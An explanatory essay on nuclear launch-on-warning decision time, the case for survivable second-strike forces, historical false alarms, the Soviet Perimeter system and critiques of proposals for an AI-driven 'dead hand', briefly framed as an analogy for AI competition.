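# Surviving a nuclear first strike instead of automating the response, and whether AI competition has an equivalent

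## Short warning time and the ways to answer it

A nuclear first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. States that fear one keep a second-strike force, which is a set of nuclear weapons they can still use to retaliate after being attacked. An attacker that expects enough of those weapons to survive has nothing to gain by striking first, and deterrence between nuclear powers depends largely on that expectation.

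When a nuclear attack seems to be under way, a country has two options for weapons whose locations the opponent knows. It can fire them after sensors report the attack but before the warheads land, which is called launch on warning. Or it can ride out the attack, which means waiting until the warheads have landed, assessing what happened, and then deciding whether and how to retaliate. Riding out the attack means losing weapons, but launching on warning means giving up the chance to check, because every step must fit within the warning time, the interval between detecting an attack and the first warhead's arrival. The United States keeps a launch-on-warning option under the official name "launch under attack", and enough of the procedure is public to follow it step by step.

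### The decision clock

An intercontinental missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine closer to the American coast might take half that or less. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, says that if the president wants to retaliate before the attack damages American weapons or the system for commanding them, detecting the attack, assessing it, deciding and launching must together take less time than the flight.

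Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, published a timeline in which an American infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch. The engines burn for four to seven minutes. The missile then coasts, leaving no plume to track.

Confirmation takes longer because it has to come from a different kind of instrument. Long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain can track the missiles only once they come within range. The American warning system uses two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, because a reflection or fault that fools a heat sensor should not also show up on radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and control calls this dual phenomenology.

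The safeguard has limits. Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, nuclear-security researchers at MIT, point out in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that neither sensor can tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead, or whether the warhead is armed. Russia has test-flown unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also bases some of its silo missiles. The two sensors are also independent only until their data are combined, so an error in the computers behind them can look like a detection by both. Some past false alarms arose this way.

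People then judge the data. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, describes analysts who estimate the scope of the possible attack and ask whether the international situation makes it plausible. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) uses open sources to construct a fictional scenario in which the operator at the warning console has less than two minutes to evaluate and report the alert. The report sets off a series of conferences, or calls over dedicated links, among progressively more senior officials. Many end without involving the president because the participants conclude that the warning was false.

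If the alert is not dismissed, the president joins the call. The defense secretary and the country's top officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, describe the attack and the options. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) lists what has to happen in those minutes. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who had watched many exercises as commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command. Staff must connect the president to the system, verify his identity and keep the line open. They must tell him what the attacker seems to want, which may become clear only gradually, and how each response would affect civilians, neighbouring countries and allies. The advisers he wants to consult may be hard to find.

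The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He chooses from prepared war plans in a satchel that an aide carries near him, identifies himself with codes from a card, and passes the order to the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

Missiles can be launched quickly and cannot be recalled. Estimates of the launch time depend on where one stops counting. Bruce Blair, an expert on US nuclear command cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), estimated that the war room would execute the order in about a minute, and that the land-based Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes and the submarines in fifteen. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. But a missile just out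 of its silo is still close to where warheads are about to explode. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) lists among its declassified documents, estimated that the Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

### How long the president has

Published estimates of how much of the half hour the president would have to decide range from zero to twenty minutes. They differ mostly because analysts subtract different things from the half hour.

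Lewis gives the shortest estimate of the time to decide on a response to an intercontinental attack in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk. He starts with 30 minutes, subtracts the time needed to confirm that the attack is real and to launch the missiles, and finds two to three minutes left at best. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put the figure at under ten minutes, after allowing for "mechanical or administrative steps". Montoya and Kemp estimate up to twenty minutes if the attack comes from land-based missiles, and as little as zero if it comes from submarines near the United States.

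The estimates differ on how long everything other than the president's deliberation takes during a 30-minute flight. Subtraction gives at least 27 minutes for Lewis, more than 20 for the Congressional Research Service's analysts, and as little as 10 for Montoya and Kemp. Falcone and colleagues give 25 minutes, but that is the time left after a launch sequence of at least five minutes. It still includes detection, assessment and communication, so it isn't an estimate of deliberation time alone.

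Part of the gap probably reflects when the president joins the call. If he joins while the radars are still waiting for the missiles, he has more time to decide but less information. If he joins only after confirmation, he has roughly the time Lewis gives. Twenty minutes is therefore best read as an upper limit. In a submarine attack with fifteen minutes of warning, even the lowest overhead, ten minutes, leaves only five, and a submarine closer to shore would leave none. (The overhead would be somewhat shorter, since radars detect a missile fired from nearby sooner.) Chambers and colleagues regard a decapitation attack, meant to kill the national leaders who would order retaliation or to cut their links to the forces, as the most worrying case for decision time.

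All of these figures assume that the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before they are hit. The pressure to act quickly comes mostly from these missiles. A submarine on patrol is hard to find, and a bomber can take off and still turn back. A missile in a silo cannot be hidden or moved, and the command system allows the president to fire it promptly. Even so, Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only in a massive counterforce strike (one against weapons and their command system rather than cities) that looked likely to succeed, and they call that extremely unlikely. After a small attack, hundreds of land-based missiles would remain, as well as the submarines and bombers. Nothing obliges a president to act within the window. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a standard reply to critics of the present system is that the forces can withstand an initial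 attack, so a warning does not require a launch.

### What is shortening the clock

Analysts name several newer threats to decision time. Some shorten it, while others leave it unchanged but make it harder to know what the sensors are showing.

Cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly faster than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, come up most often. Chambers and colleagues warned that late detection of such weapons could compress the time for a response, and Montoya and Kemp go further, calling them undetectable by current sensors. Cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles, and the main worry is that they are hard to detect. They fly low and leave no large rocket plume, so the warning could come very late or never. "Undetectable" seems too strong for a hypersonic glider that rides up on a ballistic rocket, because an infrared satellite can see the rocket's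 plume and give the first alert on time. Confirmation comes late, because the glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead and ground radars pick it up later. The glider can also turn, so its target stays unclear.

An attack on the warning satellites would leave less time to respond and make an alarm harder to confirm. US intelligence agencies describe Russian and Chinese systems that could disrupt or destroy American satellites, and Montoya and Kemp mention ground-based lasers as a simple way to blind them. Without the satellites, officials would not detect a missile until it came within radar range, many minutes later, and they could no longer check satellite and radar data against each other. In the time left, they would also have to work out whether the satellites had malfunctioned, an attack had begun, or a third party was trying to sow confusion.

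Falcone and colleagues say that a cyber attack cuts the warning time if it uses false data to hide real missiles, but only adds doubt if the false data show missiles that don't exist. They also worry about machine learning in the warning system. Missile attacks are so rare that engineers must train the software largely on simulations, and a model fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. An operator who sees the software's output but not the raw radar data has little to check it against.

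Doubt about a warning is a reason to wait. Having less warning time is a reason not to wait, but only for a state that believes it must fire before the warheads land.

### The possible answers

Better warning is the least controversial remedy, and governments spend heavily on it. The Pentagon's request for 2026 included $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking and counted on another $9.4 billion from separate legislation. The money is meant partly for replacement satellites and eventually for many small ones in lower orbits, which an attacker would find harder to eliminate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes work on software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and discard false missile tracks, though she doubts that such software can judge whether a real launch is a real threat, since that depends on politics. If a satellite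 already detects a missile one minute after launch, a better one can add at most one minute of warning. New sensors can confirm an attack sooner and detect weapons that the present ones miss, but they cannot lengthen the missile's flight. Larger gains would have to come from noticing an opponent's preparations before launch, and Chambers and colleagues judged that American attention to such signs had slackened since the Cold War. Accepting less accurate warnings can also gain time. According to the Nautilus Institute (2026), a released Strategic Command instruction accepts possible false warnings in regional theatres in exchange for more time to alert the forces there.

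People can also respond faster. Chambers and colleagues recommend a handbook for nuclear crises, clearer displays, briefings in language that an elected official would use, and above all practice, since most of the senior advisers who would join the call have barely rehearsed it. These changes would waste less time, but three minutes would still be too short to weigh a decision about nuclear war.

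Automation goes further by giving machines part of the work between warning and launch. That work can be limited to sorting sensor data, or it can include the launch decision itself, which the Soviet Union partly automated with Perimeter, a system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership was dead. American policy keeps a human "in the loop" for the decision to use nuclear weapons, while General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Automation saves the time people would spend conferring, but a machine can't detect that something about the situation makes no sense unless its designers planned for that beforehand.

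The remaining answer is to build forces and command systems that would still work after an attack. The president then has no deadline, because he can wait and still be able to retaliate. Winnefeld proposes that a president who doubts a warning could order a response to begin some hours later, and cancel it if no attack arrives. This makes sense only if weapons would survive to carry out the order. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy stated that US forces are set up to withstand an initial attack and do not rely on launch under attack.

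The United States has still kept the option to launch its missiles on attack. Chambers and colleagues considered giving it up and advised against it, because an attacker who cannot be sure of catching the missiles in their silos has one more reason not to try. They also wanted more survivable forces. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, War on the Rocks' reply to Montoya and Kemp, likewise argues that the option exists to strengthen deterrence and that missile survival is secondary. A state with survivable forces therefore does not need to launch quickly, but it may still want the ability to do so.

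The following discussion covers the survivability of weapons and command systems under attack, and how long it allows a state to wait before responding. The same question arises about artificial intelligence. Each competitor has a reason to drop whatever slows it down, both in a conflict between systems that act faster than people can review them and in the race to develop more capable ones. A missile submarine lets its owner respond slowly without being disarmed, but it is not obvious what would do the same for a competitor in AI.

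## Why a force that survives attack removes the need for speed

American strategists worked out the case for riding out an attack in the late 1950s, while debating whether nuclear weapons deterred an attack simply by existing. Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that they did not. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Most of the writers he was answering thought two nuclear powers would deter each other almost automatically, because a war would destroy both.

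### What it takes to strike second

The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that attacking the United States would be folly even if Russia had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that this assumes the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million.

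The number of weapons a country owns before an attack is therefore a poor measure of what it can do afterwards. Wohlstetter listed six obstacles between a weapon in peacetime and a target destroyed in retaliation. The force has to operate for years at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. It has to survive the attack. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles need enough range to reach enemy territory, and they have to get past its defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Losses compound at each stage. If, for illustration, four-fifths of the force got past each of the last five obstacles, only about a third would get past them all.

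Buying more weapons was an expensive solution. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a single intercontinental missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

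He compared two sides with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in the Old West. Whoever fires first will probably kill the other and may escape unharmed, so even a side that wants peace takes a terrible risk by waiting. Protecting the forces removes the reward for firing first.

Protection also makes it easier to take precautions against accidents. Wohlstetter's example was the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious but uncertain warning and turned back unless they received a further order to attack. If a radio failed during a false alarm, the bomber came home. If the rule had been to attack unless ordered to return, the same failure could have started a war. Missiles cannot turn back, so he expected leaders to demand clearer evidence and take longer to decide before firing them.

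### How each side's fear feeds the other's

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, analyzed how the fear of a first strike could cause one. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), in which he imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, and the other may be about to shoot for the same reason.

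In Schelling's simplest model, such fears do not build on each other without limit. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if the other side surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known probability of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or by mistake. If that probability is 0.2 for both, a side that means to hold back can expect a score of 0.64 and a side that attacks can expect 0.4, so both hold back. If the probability is 0.8, the expected scores are 0.04 for meaning to hold back and 0.1 for attacking, so both attack and score 0.

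The threshold is one minus the score for a successful surprise, or 0.5 here. Below it, each side can see that the other has too little reason to shoot, so worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing.

The spiral appears once Schelling adds an unreliable warning system. Its operators can mistake seagulls for bombers or miss real bombers, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Both sides end up more ready to launch than they would be under a binding agreement.

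In the symmetrical version of the model, if a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, the best agreement would be to have no warning systems at all. Schelling saw that governments would struggle to enforce such an agreement, because nobody can observe how much evidence the other side will demand in an emergency.

Survivable forces change the model by making surprise less valuable. If most of the victim's retaliatory force survives, a surprise attack is hardly better for the attacker than a simultaneous one. Suppose the attacker's score for a surprise attack falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the victim's loss shrinks to match. Each side then holds back unless the chance that the other will attack unprovoked exceeds 0.9. Schelling concluded that if neither side could destroy the other's power to strike back, neither would be strongly tempted to go first, and both would have less need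 to react quickly to a possible false alarm. He added that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, pointed out that a country that can wait is less likely to attack in panic. An opponent that knows this has less reason to panic too. Faster warning doesn't have this effect, because each alarm still forces a choice between starting a war by mistake and losing the means to retaliate.

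Wohlstetter had acknowledged that some of the measures that protect a force, such as keeping it on alert, spreading it out and moving it around, also make accidents more likely. Schelling answered that an accident leads to war only if someone decides to attack because of it. Bombers constantly in the air with weapons aboard may crash more often, but a government that knows they are safe from a surprise attack has less reason to treat a crash, or a strange radar signal, as the start of a war. This is a good reply to the fear that an accident will set off a war, but it doesn't address the danger of the accident itself.

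### McNamara's 10,000 missiles

Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, reportedly chose survival over speed. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, wanted to deploy MIDAS, an early satellite system for detecting missile launches, and argued that it would make launch on warning possible. According to a witness, McNamara was "furious" and told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs".

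The National Security Archive traces the story to an interview with Jack Ruina, cited by the historian Jeffrey Richelson, so it rests on one person's memory. The documents from the time are less clear. In November 1961 McNamara told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. But he was answering a question about what was possible. His later decisions are consistent with the remark Ruina recalled. In August 1962 he ruled against deploying MIDAS because he thought it cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that hardened silos had made early warning less important. He didn't want 10,000 missiles either. When the Air Force asked for 1,200 Minutemen, he decided that 1,000 were enough.

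The figure of 10,000 missiles was surely rhetorical, but the reasoning is sound. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of such a force would leave 1,000 missiles. Wohlstetter's objection to relying on numbers applies less here, because he was describing bombers parked together, while an attacker must aim at least one warhead at each separate silo.

Launch on warning offered a cheaper way to save the missiles, and around 1969 Senator William Fulbright and other opponents of missile defence promoted it as an alternative. Ford (2010), a former US arms-control official, recalls in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that Wohlstetter spoke out against them, warning that a presumption of quick launch would make nuclear war by mistake more likely.

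### When launching early would pay

A simple calculation illustrates how survivability affects the decision after an alarm, although nobody can measure most of the quantities in it.

Let p be the chance that the warning is real, and V the value of retaliating with the full force. Let s be the share of that value that survives if the leader waits, and L the loss from launching on a false alarm. Launching at once has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)L. Waiting has an expected value of psV, because a false alarm then costs nothing and a real attack leaves the share s. Launching early is better only if

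p > L / (L + V(1 − s))

Schelling states the same rule as odds for a player deciding whether to strike first. The player should attack only if the odds that the other side will attack exceed the harm the player would suffer from attacking in error divided by the harm it would suffer from failing to attack. Survivability reduces the harm from failing to attack, which raises the threshold by an amount that depends on how the leader weighs V against L.

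| Share of retaliatory value that survives waiting (s) | Threshold if V = L | Threshold if V = 10L | Threshold if L = 10V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If V equals L and nothing would survive, a leader should launch once the warning is more likely than not to be real. If nine-tenths of the value would survive, the leader should wait unless the chance that the warning is real is above 91 percent. If everything would survive, the leader has no reason to hurry, even if the warning is certain to be real.

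A leader who cared ten times as much about retaliating as about avoiding a mistaken launch would still fire at even odds when s is 0.9. It is hard to see why anyone would have those priorities, since launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war that would probably destroy the leader's own country. L should therefore be much larger than V. The last column then applies, and a leader should demand 91 percent certainty even if waiting would mean losing the whole force. This slightly weakens the case for survivability, because a leader with a vulnerable force should usually wait too. But a leader who expects to lose everything by waiting may not reason so calmly, and an opponent can't count on that restraint.

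s is a share of value, which can differ greatly from the share of weapons. In the 10,000-missile example, only a tenth of the missiles survive, but s is still close to 1 if those 1,000 missiles can do everything the country wants from retaliation.

The chance p depends on how often real attacks happen as well as on how good the sensors are. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the White House national security staff, reported that a new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. If real attacks came once a century on average, about one satellite alarm in a hundred would be real, which is far below almost every threshold in the table. Radar confirmation would raise p. An international crisis would also raise p, even if the sensors worked no better than before, which is why the same false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis.

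The formula starts at the alarm, so it leaves out the deterrent effect that defenders claim the launch option has before any attack.

Launch on warning also treats every real attack as a massive one. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote against the policy in 1969. According to *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine for politically active scientists, he thought it technically workable but feared its consequences after a false alarm or a small or accidental Soviet attack. Even when the warning is accurate, most of the force will survive a small attack, so a quick launch gains little and turns a limited disaster into a general war.

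More fundamentally, V may not be positive. The threat of retaliation exists to prevent an attack, so it has failed once an attack comes. Carrying it out would kill millions of people without bringing back anyone killed in the first strike. If V is zero or negative, there is no reason to launch early, whatever the value of s.

V may be positive because retaliation might destroy weapons that the attacker has held back. But this benefit shrinks as the defender waits, even if the defender's missiles are perfectly safe, because the attacker can fire the remaining weapons in the meantime. In the 1960s American planners assigned Minuteman missiles mainly to about 600 "time-urgent" Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Survivable forces remove the need for speed if the aim is to punish an attacker, but they reduce it much less if the aim is to destroy weapons before the attacker launches them. Even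 a fast response may not achieve the second aim. In 1979 William Odom, a military aide on the White House staff, objected that the new American launch-under-attack option was aimed at empty silos.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a false warning of a large Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computer. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes, though fighter aircraft had already taken off.

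On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then many more. The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command centres. This equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers called off the alert because the numbers made no sense, the screens at different centres disagreed, and the sensors showed no missiles. The same fault set off another alarm three days later.

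On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very poor, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the report. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars found nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

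Defenders of the warning systems say that this shows the safeguards working. None of the three alarms led to a launch order. Designers added the second type of sensor and the human checks because they expected individual parts to fail. Some years before the 1979 alarm, analysts at the defence contractor McDonnell Douglas had concluded that there was only an "infinitesimal" chance that two systems measuring different things would give matching false alarms at the same time.

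Critics reply that this reasoning fails if a single fault can affect every layer, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If each of two independent sensors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack on any given day, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if a computer that handles the data from both has a one-in-ten-thousand chance per day of generating a false report of an attack, leaders will see a false attack that seems to come from both sensors about once in 27 years, and better sensors will hardly change that. These numbers are made up, but the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did begin in equipment downstream of the sensors.

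Ford borrows the political scientist Scott Sagan's name for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls". A false alarm that someone catches can be proof that the system works or a sign that luck is running out. Three cases are too few to tell which, because safeguards that failed one time in five would still have about an even chance of working three times in a row. Defenders of the system can also cite the many smaller alarms that officers dismissed, but those were easier to dismiss.

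The three cases somewhat support the critics. In 1979 and 1980 the officers could bypass the faulty equipment and check the sensor data directly, so the defenders are right that a planned safeguard worked. But the 1980 fault was easy to spot because the numbers were absurd, and in 1983 much depended on one officer's judgment that five missiles were too few. A fault that showed several hundred missiles in a believable pattern during a crisis would have been much harder to dismiss.

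Survivable forces don't prevent false alarms, but they give leaders time to wait for evidence that doesn't depend on the warning system. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel warned that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was in progress without confirmation of nuclear explosions. A president whose forces can survive an attack can wait for that confirmation instead of launching before the warheads land. If the predicted time of impact passes and nothing explodes, the president will know the alarm was false.

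## Automated retaliation as the rival answer

A state that waits for confirmed explosions before retaliating is vulnerable to decapitation, even if its missiles would survive. Machines could reduce this risk in two ways, which writers on the nuclear "dead hand" often confuse.

A state could automate the decision to launch before impact. If software classified the warning data as an attack, it would start the response while the warheads were still in flight. The deadline would not change, but people would have a smaller part in the decision, or none.

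A state could also arrange for machines, or officers with delegated authority, to retaliate after impact if its leaders were dead. Such an arrangement can require nuclear explosions on the country's own territory before any retaliation, and those are much harder to mistake than dots on a radar screen. Leaders who trust it can wait, because killing them would no longer prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was mainly of this kind.

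### How Perimeter works

In peacetime the Soviet command system could not transmit a launch order until the leaders sent what specialists call a preliminary command. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the procedure. After an alarm, a duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from portable terminals. It connected the channels for a launch order but launched nothing, so they could send it on evidence too weak to justify a launch. In a severe crisis they could probably send it before any alarm.

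The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Surviving leaders could order retaliation or decide against it. Podvig thinks they might not have answered a single missile, or even a single explosion, if they took it for an accident.

The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post the authority to order a launch if the leaders were gone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three conditions for such a launch. The equipment had to confirm that it had no contact with the supreme commander. A network of detectors, which apparently picked up seismic waves and other effects of nuclear explosions, had to register explosions inside the country. The supreme commander had to have authorized this kind of retaliation beforehand. Podvig adds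 that the reserve post would also have had to establish that the General Staff's central command post was lost.

The last decision then fell to the people on duty. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a fairly junior official in a protected bunker who would receive the authority to launch.

If the order came, command rockets would take off and broadcast it, together with the authorization codes, over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations. The order could therefore reach the surviving weapons even if the attack had destroyed every cable and command post in between.

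The Soviet military tested this link in flight. Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984, in what looked like an ordinary test. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, a less reliable source, gives a matching account in which a command rocket launched that month sent a launch command in mid-flight to a heavy R-36M missile. It dates the start of Perimeter's regular duty to January 1985.

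### Whether a person makes the decision

Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically if an attack killed or disabled the top commanders. RAND analysts describe a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, and they list a false indication from Perimeter as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. In some descriptions, losing contact with the leadership is enough to launch the command rockets, with no mention of explosions as a condition.

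Podvig has the better evidence, because he draws on Soviet documents. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a period of threat and announced to the adversary. The idea did not get enough support from the leaders, and the system never operated that way. The 2001 chapter describes the original plan, in which the supreme commander would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order in time. The planners dropped this plan partly because the stop order might fail.

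Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "automatic". Once the command rockets were in the air, silo missiles could launch without their crews, so that step was automatic even if a person had given the order.

Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom that person had. An officer with strict instructions to launch whenever the conditions are met adds little judgment. The officer's freedom matters because the technical conditions are not independent. A single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow could register on the detectors and silence the leadership at the same moment. In peacetime the missing preliminary command would still block a launch. In a crisis the leaders might already have sent it, and the only remaining safeguard would be an officer who decided that one explosion was not enough to justify a launch.

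The system's present state is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described Perimeter as working and improved, but he has an interest in having adversaries believe it.

### Did it let Soviet leaders wait?

Adam Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, want the United States to build its own dead hand. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, they suggest that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its dead hand system, partly so that its leaders could ride out a first strike without losing the ability to retaliate.

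In principle this makes sense, because s, the share of retaliatory value that survives waiting, depends on the command system as well as the weapons. Suppose that weapons worth nine-tenths of the full force would survive, but a launch order would have only a one-in-five chance of reaching them. Then s is 0.18, and a leader who minds a mistaken launch as much as he values retaliation should fire if the warning is more than 55 percent likely to be real. If a backup like Perimeter raised the order's chance to nine in ten, s would be 0.81 and the threshold would rise to 84 percent.

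The backup would do much less for a state with vulnerable weapons. If only a fifth of the force's value survived, the same improvement in communications would raise the threshold from 51 to 55 percent. Perimeter could therefore complement survivable missiles but not replace them. The calculation leaves out the chance that the backup causes a mistaken launch.

The history only partly supports the claim. Soviet planners had decided to ride out an attack before retaliating more than a decade before Perimeter went on duty. They also had little choice because, as Podvig points out, the Soviet Union had no radars far outside its borders, so its leaders would have had too little time for a true launch on warning. In the early 1980s, while engineers were finishing Perimeter, the armed forces were preparing to retaliate during an attack instead of after it, though still only once nuclear weapons had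 exploded.

Perimeter therefore did not create the policy of waiting. More plausibly, it covered the case in which that policy would have failed, where the first warheads killed everyone able to give the order. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 did not test Perimeter, because it came more than a year before the system went on duty. Perimeter's deterrent effect is also doubtful. A backup can reassure its owners even if it is secret, but it can discourage an attack on the leadership only if the attacker knows about it, and Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain its command procedures to Washington.

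### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that leaders have less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack, citing an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They considered four ways to address this problem.

The United States could build a much stronger second-strike force and absorb an attack before responding. They admitted that this might deter an attacker, but objected that many Americans would die in the first strike, that their leaders might die with them, and that the attack would damage the arsenal and the command system. Building this force would also mean putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, a radical change to a modernization programme that they expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

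Another course was to strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They called this antithetical to American values, though perhaps more acceptable than the destruction of American society. A third was to place missiles near the adversary's borders, so that its leaders would have as little time to respond as the president and would agree to arms control. If a single nuclear power refused to take part, this would fail and a race for first-strike forces would follow.

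Their fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that it would go further than Perimeter, because it would assess the incoming threat itself.

They did not firmly reject the other three options, and wrote that the choice among them was "not our primary concern". They conceded that artificial intelligence might ease the time pressure only slightly. Their follow-up five years later is more definite. The president would study a comprehensive set of attack scenarios in a peacetime conference and select a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming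 weapons, match the attack to a scenario and authorize the response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary that he had done so.

Parts of this are sensible. A president can choose better among responses to a nuclear attack over several days with advisers than in a few minutes on the phone, and manual mode would make that preparation available in a crisis while leaving the decision to the president. The fear of decapitation is also reasonable, since submarines that no attacker can find are of little use if nobody can order them to fire.

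The case against riding out an attack is weaker. Launching American missiles does not stop warheads already on their way, so the deaths that Lowther and McGiffin count against a stronger second-strike force would also occur under their automated system. That system would save those lives only if it deterred the attack better than a survivable force would, and they offer no evidence that it would.

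Automatic mode would also act before impact, so it lacks the feature of Perimeter that lets leaders wait for explosions. Lowther and McGiffin say their approach avoids giving decision-making authority to artificial intelligence, and the president would have chosen each response beforehand. But in automatic mode the software would decide whether an attack was happening, and screens in American command centres falsely showed attacks in 1979 and 1980.

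The proposed safeguard requires several algorithms of different designs to agree before data moves forward, and a person to step in if they disagree. Using different designs would catch some errors, but not those caused by faulty data that all the algorithms share. The safeguard also assumes that a qualified person is available, although a dead hand is supposed to work without one.

A system that waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the national leadership before retaliating would address the fear of decapitation with much less risk from false warnings. It would not save missiles in their silos, but those are a small part of what the United States could retaliate with.

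### Which states would automate

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states are most likely to accept risky automation when they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. Rule-based software often performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee, and an opponent can fool machine-learning systems with deceptive data. A state that expects to lose everything may still prefer an unreliable guarantee of retaliation to none, while a state that is sure of its second-strike force gains little by accepting these risks.

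The Soviet Union is the main historical case of automated retaliation. Soviet planners in the 1970s were fairly confident that many of their silo missiles would survive a first strike, provided that launch orders could reach them. They feared for the command system and partly automated it, but the same leaders refused the fully automatic mode. Insecurity seems to have made them willing to automate the transmission of a launch order and the checks before it, but not the decision to launch.

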